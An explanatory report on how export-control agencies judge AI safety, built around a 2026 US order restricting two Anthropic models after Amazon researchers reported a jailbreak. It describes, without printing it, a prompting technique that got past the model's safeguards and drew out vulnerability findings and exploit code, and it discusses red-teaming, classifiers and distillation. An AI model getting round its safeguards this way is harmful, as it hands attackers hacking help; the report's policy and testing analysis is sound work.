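# Whether export-control agencies can judge AI safety, and how they rely on outside tests

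## Export-control agencies and AI safety tests

An export-control agency decides which goods, software and technology may go to foreign countries or foreign persons. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two latest models, after officials heard of a way around the safety measures on one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that this information came from a researcher at Amazon. The order depended on a technical question that BIS had not tested itself.

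### How ordinary licensing works

BIS mostly handles "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, gives advanced semiconductors and radars as examples in *Export Controls* (2025). According to BIS guidance (2024), whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user.

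Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a radar to an airport operator abroad. Under *Part 750*, BIS's rules on export license applications, the case runs roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer classifies the radar. It looks for a match on the Commerce Control List, a catalog of technical descriptions that each carry a code. If it is unsure, it can ask BIS, which has 14 days to reply.
2. If the radar needs a license for that destination, the manufacturer applies. A typical application, as National Law Review describes it, contains technical specifications, quantities and values, details of the buyer and its owners, and a statement of what the buyer will do with the item.
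3. Within nine days of registering the application, BIS checks the classification. It then approves the application, gives notice that it intends to refuse, sends the papers back, or refers the case to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State.
4. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. BIS treats silence as no objection. Disagreements go up through a series of committees and can end with the President.
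5. BIS grants the license, with or without conditions, or sends a letter of intent to deny. The letter gives reasons as far as national security allows, and the applicant has 20 days to respond.

The whole process has a limit of 90 days, though several kinds of delay don't count toward it. BIS can also check on the buyer before it decides and after the goods arrive. Much of this work concerns diversion risk, the risk that an exported item reaches a forbidden user or is put to a forbidden use.

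The radar's own properties matter mainly at the start, when someone compares its data sheet with a list. After that, the questions are largely about who is buying, who owns the buyer, and whether the buyer's account of itself is believable. BIS does not switch the radar on at any step. For some technologies, the reviewing departments can also consult specialist groups. The March 2026 text of the rules names four, for missile technology, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing satellites, but none for AI models.

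### Deemed exports and is-informed letters

BIS's definitions, in *Part 734*, count the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. Compliance guidance from the University of Pittsburgh warns researchers that a demonstration or an oral briefing in the lab can count as one.

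A release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs and a person cannot easily read. For AI, this means the definition distinguishes letting a foreign colleague use a program from showing her how it works.

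BIS can also impose a license requirement quickly, without publishing a rule, by sending a company an is-informed letter. The letter tells the company that it now needs a license for particular items, recipients or activities. According to BIS, each letter sets out what it covers, how BIS will judge applications and how to file one, and a company that ignores it faces the same penalties as for breaking a published rule. The letters can cover items that were not previously controlled. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) gives the example of chip companies that received them in 2022, before that October's broad rule on chip exports to China. The lawyer in that report complained that the items are not on any control list and that BIS was not treating them all equally. BIS's description of the letters does not require a technical test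 before BIS sends one.

### China's catalogue

In China, the corresponding agency is the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). It issues a catalogue of controlled technologies with the Ministry of Science and Technology, first published in 2001. Technologies on the prohibited list cannot be exported, and those on the restricted list need a license, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*.

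On October 16, 2026, the two ministries proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarizes the draft. One entry would require a license to export the core technology of a large model, such as its source code and architecture, if the model used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities. While the draft is pending, companies must register such exports in advance.

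A developer can get the first two figures from its own records, but the third depends on outside tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the ranking is to come from "mainstream" testing organizations and large industry platforms, that the draft names none of them, and that such bodies often disagree. Because safety performance is one of the qualifying dimensions, the draft, read literally, makes a model more likely to need a license if it ranks among the ten safest in the world. That is odd for a safety rule but makes sense for a rule that protects valuable know-how, and ChinaTalk puts the frontier-model entry among the controls that seem aimed mainly at intellectual property. MOFCOM itself gives safety reasons for the package. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), its spokesperson cited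 the risk that malicious groups could use the technology against critical infrastructure.

### Why an online model is hard to treat as an export

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main thing its developer owns is a very large file of weights, which Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) defines as the numerical parameters that help determine the model's response to an input.

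A developer can publish a model's weights so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Or it can keep the weights and sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, describes how customers of an online service never receive the weights.

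Export law can roughly handle a published model file, because sending it abroad resembles sending any other software, although US rules exempt most software once it is public. A model offered as an online service is harder to classify. Reddie points out that the weights of such models typically stay on servers in the United States, while the use of a capability goes abroad. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export is the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself. If a French engineer in Ohio types a question into a chat window and gets back a paragraph of text, she has inspected no weights or source code, and it is not obvious that anyone has released controlled technology to her, unless the text itself contains some. Calling this a deemed export requires treating access to the model as equivalent to technical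 knowledge, and Reddie regards it as unsettled whether existing law supports that.

BIS once tried to control model weights directly. A January 2025 rule created an entry on the control list for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS later announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the entry in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records. The regulation that removed the entry also introduced a new control on remote access to computing power, though not to models. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a fixed amount of computing capacity. Export rules can evidently cover remote access,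 though it helps a good deal that computing capacity can be measured in units.

According to Akin, under MOFCOM's draft, using a restricted model through an API, an app or an online subscription would not count as an export, but installing it on infrastructure abroad would. A foreign customer would therefore need no license to use a restricted model running on servers in China. The June order in the United States, by contrast, covered every foreign user of an American service, wherever that user was.

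### What a safety test measures

None of this is relevant to whether a model is dangerous. To find that out, someone has to test the model for more than one thing.

Programmers often ask a model to read source code, such as that of a company's payroll program, and fix any security flaws. A thief would want to find the same flaws to exploit them, and the wording of a request may not show whether a programmer or a thief is asking.

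A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards off. Testers might give it programs with known flaws and record how many it finds and how difficult those are. Safeguards keep a model from giving dangerous help. They include training it to refuse, monitoring its users, and running a classifier, a separate AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. A safeguard test keeps all of these on and measures how well they hold against people who try to get past them. Testers do much of this by red-teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would to find its weaknesses.

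A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behavior, such as help with one kind of flaw when the request has a certain form. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. This is a company's account of its own product, and even if accurate, it shows only that the safeguards are hard to break. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and it doubts that any developer can currently prevent every narrow one.

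Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other available tools. If an ordinary scanning program finds the same flaws in the payroll code, the thief has gained very little from the model. Anthropic made this kind of claim about the demonstration behind the June order. The company wrote that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

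An official who learns that a model has been jailbroken would still need to know how much the method unlocks, how good the model is at it, and what else the attacker could have used. A universal jailbreak of a weak model gives an attacker almost nothing, but a narrow jailbreak of a strong model could matter a great deal if no other tool offers the single behavior it unlocks.

### Measuring, setting the limit and acting

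Deciding about a model on safety grounds involves three separate jobs: measuring the risk, setting how much risk is acceptable, and using legal power to stop the model, allow it or attach conditions.

With the radar, there is little need to separate measuring from judging, because the government wrote the technical limit into the control list long before the sale. The manufacturer has the radar's figures on file, and BIS compares them with the limit before it considers the buyer. AI safeguards have no such limit. Suppose a tester reports that a skilled attacker, after 200 hours, got a model to reveal serious flaws in one program out of fifty. That may be a very good measurement, but someone still has to decide whether one in fifty is too many.

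Hoefer describes two ways to decide which models to restrict. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government restricts a model only if it materially expands what an adversary could do with what is already available. Under a capability-based approach, the presence of a sensitive capability is enough, even if other available models have it. The same test results could therefore lead the government to restrict a model under the second approach but not the first. Hoefer finds serious arguments for both. Restricting what everyone already has hurts American firms and their allies a lot and denies a determined adversary little. But a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread, and it may act too late if it waits for proof that the capability is new. He adds that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was already evaluating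 frontier models when the June order came, but no published standard linked its findings to consequences.

People in a dispute tend to confuse measuring a model's flaws with setting the limit for action. Anthropic reports a measurement when it writes that other models find the same flaws, and an outside tester can check it. The company also argues that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people can use, which is a proposed limit. Anthropic may be right about that too, but no test can confirm it, and the company has a large commercial interest in the answer. BIS's legal authority does not help with either question. The agency can issue an order even if the measurement behind it is wrong, and a tester who knows it is wrong cannot lift the order.

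## How the US Commerce Department stopped and then allowed Claude Fable 5

The order lasted eighteen days, from June 12 to June 30, 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic three letters in that time. The first required a license for two models, the second exempted a list of trusted users of one model, and the third withdrew the requirement. Much of what is publicly known about the reasons comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, most of them close to one side or the other.

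### Testing and release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix software flaws. Someone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos. That would be serious because Mythos can write attacks on software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

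The technical judgment at this stage came from the government, private and company red-teamers who had found no universal jailbreak. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic did not name the US agency or say how much of the work each group did. CAISI is the most likely candidate because it had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release and, with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had already attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on earlier models.

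It is harder to establish whether the government also approved the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company worked with the government to test Fable 5 and received its approval to deploy it, as reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes a claim of "explicit approval" to Anthropic itself. But two days earlier, in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company had made the weaker claim that Anthropic notified the government several times of the planned release and the government did not object. No official confirms or denies the approval in any of these three reports, and Anthropic's posts of June 12 and June 30 mention government testing but do not claim that anyone approved the June 9 release.

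The government also had no formal approval to give. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) notes that the order explicitly avoided a licensing regime. "Approval" could have meant a good test result, an encouraging remark on a call, or silence after a notice. The source does not identify the agency that gave it, and agencies may well have disagreed. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

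If the claim is true, the government reversed itself within three days. Its testers could still have been right, because a report of a narrow jailbreak was consistent with all their known findings.

### Amazon's report

Such a report came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. Amazon also offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. Amazon's researchers were stress-testing Fable 5 after its release. According to Anthropic, they found a way to prompt the model that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw.

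Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, according to Herrera and Nolan. Two sources familiar with Amazon told them that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger of cyberattacks on the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. He also stressed that the cyber capabilities of all companies' frontier models worried him.

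At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. It is much less clear what they reported. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, which would be close to a universal jailbreak for hacking. Anthropic describes a single technique that gave access to routine defensive work. The two descriptions cannot both be true of the same technique, and Amazon has not said publicly which is right. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

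Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios on the record that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the model what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report, so her expert opinion is hardly an independent review.

### The calls and the letter of June 12

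According to IAPP, citing Politico, a series of tense calls on Friday, June 12 included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick. The list is incomplete, but it includes nobody from CAISI. Amodei reportedly didn't persuade officials because they felt that Amazon's findings were proof enough.

In the administration's account, Anthropic left it no choice. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote on X that Amodei had called the jailbreak no serious risk and refused to fix it, and that the administration then reluctantly issued the controls (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). An unnamed senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in its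 response. There was already some distrust. The White House said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organization abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had revoked that access without any such threat.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Another source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. In its statement that night, Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of one potential narrow jailbreak, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official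 said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while the source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The more important disagreement is about what the government asked for. Sacks says the company refused to fix the jailbreak, while the company source says the government ordered it to take the models offline. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration demanded that the company do one or the other. The 90-minute deadline may have left only the option of taking the models offline, because it is hard to see how anyone could train and check a new classifier in that time.

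Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before sending either model abroad or giving it to any foreign person anywhere. The Commerce Department did not publish the letter. Bloomberg and Reuters saw copies, and a press article reproduced by Rep. Liccardo's office says Bloomberg published its copy.

Reuters and Bloomberg describe the letter's contents slightly differently. Reuters reports that Lutnick acted because officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg, in Business Standard, reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, although he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Both accounts could be true if Lutnick named the danger that those laws address but gave no evidence that these models posed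 it. That would also fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

Officials and others gave reporters further reasons, and each would have needed a different kind of expertise:

- **The jailbreak.** An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Checking this takes a safeguard test.
- **Chinese access.** One person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. This is a question for intelligence agencies, and no test of Fable's safeguards would answer it. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.
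- **Unprepared defenses.** The official who spoke to Axios also said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, perhaps within a few weeks. Judging that requires knowledge of the government's networks more than of the model.
- **The company's attitude.** A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix or pause access. Nobody can test for that.

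Critics suspected that a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department had played a part in Commerce's decision to stop Fable 5, but Sacks denied this. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

### From the shutdown to the list of trusted partners

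Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, although Lutnick's letter did not require it to cut off Americans. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Unlike a radar seller, an online service with hundreds of millions of users mostly does not know who its customers are. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it barred even the company's Canadian and British staff from research and development, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*.

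Bloomberg summarized Anthropic's public response as calling the order disproportionate. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts", but that this order did not meet that standard. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and Cairncross in an open letter to lift the restrictions.

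Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after June 12, a person close to the company told Reuters. Officials told Axios that the Commerce Department had arranged to meet three of the staff, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, on June 15. Cairncross joined that day's meeting. Separate meetings with the CIA and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, were also scheduled. The reports do not name the government's technical staff in the room.

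Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had reached an impasse by June 16. They cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts believe no known method can provide. If officials did begin with that demand, they later dropped it. On June 18 Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint way to judge whether future jailbreaks were dangerous.

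Lutnick addressed his second letter, dated June 26, to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick wrote in it that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give the model to the organizations on an attached list, or to foreign employees of those organizations or of Anthropic. The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

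Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed under export control. That order fits ordinary export licensing, where an agency can accept a dangerous item because it trusts the named recipients, better than it fits a worry about jailbreaks, since Mythos users had much less to get around. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter refers to an evaluation of diversion risks, which is routine work for BIS. The "safeguards" Lutnick had in mind may have included limits on who could use the model as well as limits on its answers. None of the passages that reporters quote names a technical test or a tester.

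### The new classifier and the end of the controls

Fable 5 needed a different solution, because a list of approved users doesn't work for a model meant for the general public. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that specific technique over 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Amazon, which had reported the failure, also helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

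Anthropic wrote on June 30 that CAISI's researchers had tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also credits Anthropic for the news of the test. Neither *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) nor Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes anyone from CAISI. CAISI may not have been free to comment. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, administration officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

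Anthropic had an interest in a favorable summary, though misquoting part of the department that had just lifted the order would have been risky. The larger problem is that the sentence omits the length of the test, the attacks CAISI tried and how often they worked. "Extraordinarily strong" may also be Anthropic's wording rather than CAISI's. The sentence applies to the earlier safeguards as much as to the new ones. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its opinion cannot explain why Fable 5 needed a license on June 12 but not on June 30. The known changes between those dates were a classifier aimed mainly at one technique and a set of promises.

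Lutnick's third letter lists those promises. According to Thomas and colleagues, who cite a copy, Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report any malicious activity to it. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In a public post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he linked the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. He also wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This was the government's second approval of the model if it had already approved it before June 9.

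Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations. The company no longer needed a license, but it continued to coordinate with the government on wider access.

### Where technical judgment entered

In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, about the June 12 order. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that another part of the Commerce Department handles assessments, and he pointed to CAISI. He also said that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not required it. The Defense, Energy and State departments, which review ordinary license applications, therefore had no formal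 part in it.

Kessler said where in the department the expertise sits, but not when anyone used it. Jassy spoke to Bessent on June 11, and Anthropic had the letter by the following evening, so CAISI would have had about a day to obtain Amazon's report and try the technique before the letter went out. That is possible, because Amazon shared its report with officials on Thursday night, according to Axios, and Anthropic called the technique simple. Kessler may instead have meant evaluations from before the release. Officials could have learned from those how capable the underlying model was, but the evaluations could not have covered a bypass that Amazon found afterwards.

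Outside testers contributed before the release, and CAISI had tested the new safeguards by the time the controls ended. The press accounts of the day officials decided to stop the models describe only two pieces of technical work, Amazon's finding and Anthropic's reply. Both companies had a lot of money at stake. Government experts may also have worked on the question that day without reporters learning of it.

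It is also unclear how much CAISI's test contributed to the withdrawal. By then Anthropic had made its promises, security experts had protested publicly, and the government had gained some of the weeks that one official said it needed to harden its own systems. Any of these could have mattered more than the test. The quick reversal also does not prove that the order was a mistake. If officials had sound intelligence that a hostile military was about to use the models, they could have been right to act before any safeguard test, with good reason to keep that evidence out of the letter.

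## What a licence decision on an AI model has to establish

The two legal grounds for requiring a license for Fable 5 in Lutnick's June 12 letter concern a technology's importance to national security and the people who might obtain it. Neither refers to safeguards or jailbreaks, so Lutnick did not need to show that the model's safeguards had failed. The expertise an agency needs therefore depends first on what the law requires it to find, which even a very good safety test may not establish.

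### The two legal grounds

Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), identify the grounds as section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers.

Section 4817 covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, sets out a procedure:

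1. The President leads a standing process in which the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State identify such technologies. They use public and classified information, reviews of foreign investments, and advisory committees.
2. They consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread.
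3. They give public notice and take comments.
4. The Secretary of Commerce sets controls on the technologies that this process has identified. He can publish a regulation or use an interim control, such as telling one company that it needs a license.
5. In choosing how strict to be, he considers the destination countries and the possible uses and users.

A capability evaluation would help with the first step, because a model that can't do much is unlikely to be essential to national security. A version of Anthropic's argument that other public models could find the same flaws could apply at the second step. If foreign developers already have equivalent models, a US control does little to limit access to that capability. None of the steps requires a test of the model's safeguards.

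It is doubtful that Lutnick followed this procedure. Section 4817 allows interim controls on technology "identified pursuant to" the interagency process, which suggests that the identification must come before the controls and only the new regulation can come after. In their *letter to commerce department on frontier model export controls* (2026), Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public-notice steps and, if not, what allowed it to skip them. Kessler later told a House committee that the order needed no interagency review, according to S&P Global. The department would have a better defense if it could show that the agencies had already identified advanced AI models. An export-control expert told Reuters, in a story carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that the department had never used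 this power before.

Section 744.22(b) of BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* is narrower. It lets the agency tell a company that it needs a license because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, among them China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. The rule names some of the users, such as Russia's Main Intelligence Directorate (GRU) and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A military-intelligence "end use", as the rule defines it, includes developing, operating or repairing listed military equipment in support of such a user. BIS can also act on the risk that the item will reach the user, so it does not have to predict what the GRU would do with a model.

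BIS therefore has to find that such a service could plausibly get the item, and that this would be bad enough to justify requiring a license. The section defines the uses and the users but not "unacceptable", and it requires no technical test. The best evidence would come from intelligence agencies and from the developer's customer records. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the reported hacking abilities of the two models gave the finding a factual basis. But they call it unprecedented to use a rule about particular countries to require a license for every foreign person.

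Oddly, that breadth meant that Anthropic would have faced a presumption of denial if it had applied for a licence to serve a French hospital. BIS reviews every application under section 744.22 with that presumption, which makes sense for a shipment that might end up with the GRU. The presumption may be one reason why Lutnick's later letters restored access through exemptions rather than licences.

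### Whether online access is an export

Both grounds apply only if somebody exports, reexports or transfers an item. If a customer in Lyon receives no export when she types a question to Fable 5, BIS can't stop her on either ground, however dangerous the model is.

The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* distinguishes Anthropic's foreign employees, who probably receive technology if they work directly with the weights, from its foreign customers, who see only the model's answers.

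BIS's past statements favor the customer. Mayer Brown's lawyers cite advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the agency's website, in which BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The Harvard essay adds that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it reveals nothing. Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill is weaker evidence for the customer's position, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), takes a safer route by applying to shipments of chips, since shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export.

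The essay predicts that the government will reply with an argument about distillation, in which an outsider sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. On this argument, access amounts to release if it lets a rival rebuild much of the model. The essay responds that BIS leaves object code out of its deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can work backwards from it, slowly and with difficulty, to something like the source code. This is a good answer if distillation is also slow and difficult, but a much weaker one if distillation is cheap and works well. BIS would need technical advice to know which is true.

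The essay also discusses another theory, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Export rules define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some item, so an individual answer from a model might count as technology if it contained such information. But Lutnick imposed the requirement on the models themselves. According to Mayer Brown's lawyers, he did not identify any controlled items that the models are necessary for. To use this theory properly, BIS would have to show that a model provides the relevant information with its safeguards on, which requires both a capability evaluation and a safeguard test.

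Section 4817 may also have a limit of its own. The law behind most US sanctions protects trade in "informational materials", and section 4817 bars the Secretary from controlling any technology described in the provision that contains this protection. The protection may well provide an argument against Lutnick's first ground, although the Harvard essay describes it as something that the export regulations lack. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, raised the protection in a lawsuit on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew the license requirement.

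Under the present rules, the case against treating ordinary chatbot use as an export looks stronger. A Lawfare article found a "facially plausible" legal framework for the order, but it appeared before the letter was public, so it could not address the grounds Lutnick chose.

### Where the legal and safety questions meet

The first three questions below come from the law and the last three from safety testing.

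| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the technology essential to national security? | Capability evaluations, knowledge of foreign progress, and a judgment about the effects of controls |
| Could a hostile military-intelligence service get it? | Intelligence reports, customer records, and checks on the security of the developer's servers |
| Does online access release technology? | Legal analysis, and perhaps tests of how much an outsider can copy through distillation |
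| What can the model do? | A capability evaluation |
| How well do its safeguards hold? | A safeguard test |
| What uplift remains? | A comparison with other available tools on the same tasks |

Suppose a GRU officer opens a Fable account through a front company in Cyprus. Spotting the front company is ordinary work for BIS. If BIS and Anthropic both miss it, the harm depends on what the officer can get out of the model. Strong safeguards would limit him to about what any other customer gets, but a universal jailbreak would give him something close to Mythos. The legal question of whether a diversion risk is "unacceptable" therefore depends partly on the safety question of how much the diverted item would give the wrong person.

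Small changes to the story separate them. If the officer steals the weights, he can run the model on his own machines without Anthropic's classifiers, so BIS learns almost nothing from a test of how well those classifiers work. The capability evaluation still matters a great deal. If he keeps his account but uses it only to translate recipes, a military-intelligence user has the item, but no harm has followed. If an American criminal in Ohio uses the same jailbreak to attack a hospital, the danger may be as great as with the officer, but export law doesn't apply because nobody has exported anything. Anthropic's shutdown happened to cut him off too.

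The reverse case is a model with weak safeguards and a trustworthy user. A utility company that defends its own network may need a model that discusses attacks freely, and BIS can reasonably allow this if it trusts the company and its security. A poor result on a safeguard test would then not be a reason to refuse a licence.

In their letter, the four representatives asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk and, separately, for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including ones with published weights, had the same capability. Section 744.22(b) requires a finding on the military-intelligence risk. A careful official would want the evidence covered by the other requests before making that finding, but the rule does not require BIS to collect it.

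### The AI Diffusion Rule

An agency can avoid most of this testing if it restricts models by a number that is easy to measure. The usual number is training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations that the developer's chips perform while training the model. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the small pieces, often short words or parts of words, that a developer divides the training data into. The developer knows both quantities before training begins.

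BIS set a limit of 10^26 training operations in the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 rule that covered unpublished weights as well as chips. According to ChinaTalk, the figure came from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, and California later used it in its own AI law. The number is a proxy for capability, on the assumption that more training generally produces a more capable model.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026 but never enforced it, so the rule provides no evidence of how well a compute threshold works in practice.

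The control on weights was therefore still in the regulations, unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. It would not have given him what he wanted, because it applied to sending the weights abroad, and Fable's customers never received them. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on its control list, once it has identified the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers would then know the limit in advance. But identifying those features would take a good deal of testing, even if BIS had to do it only once.

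### China's Announcement 48

MOFCOM and the science ministry published the draft in October 2026 as part of their Announcement 48. The draft's entry for large models covers source code, architecture, weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), and methods for faster training and operation.

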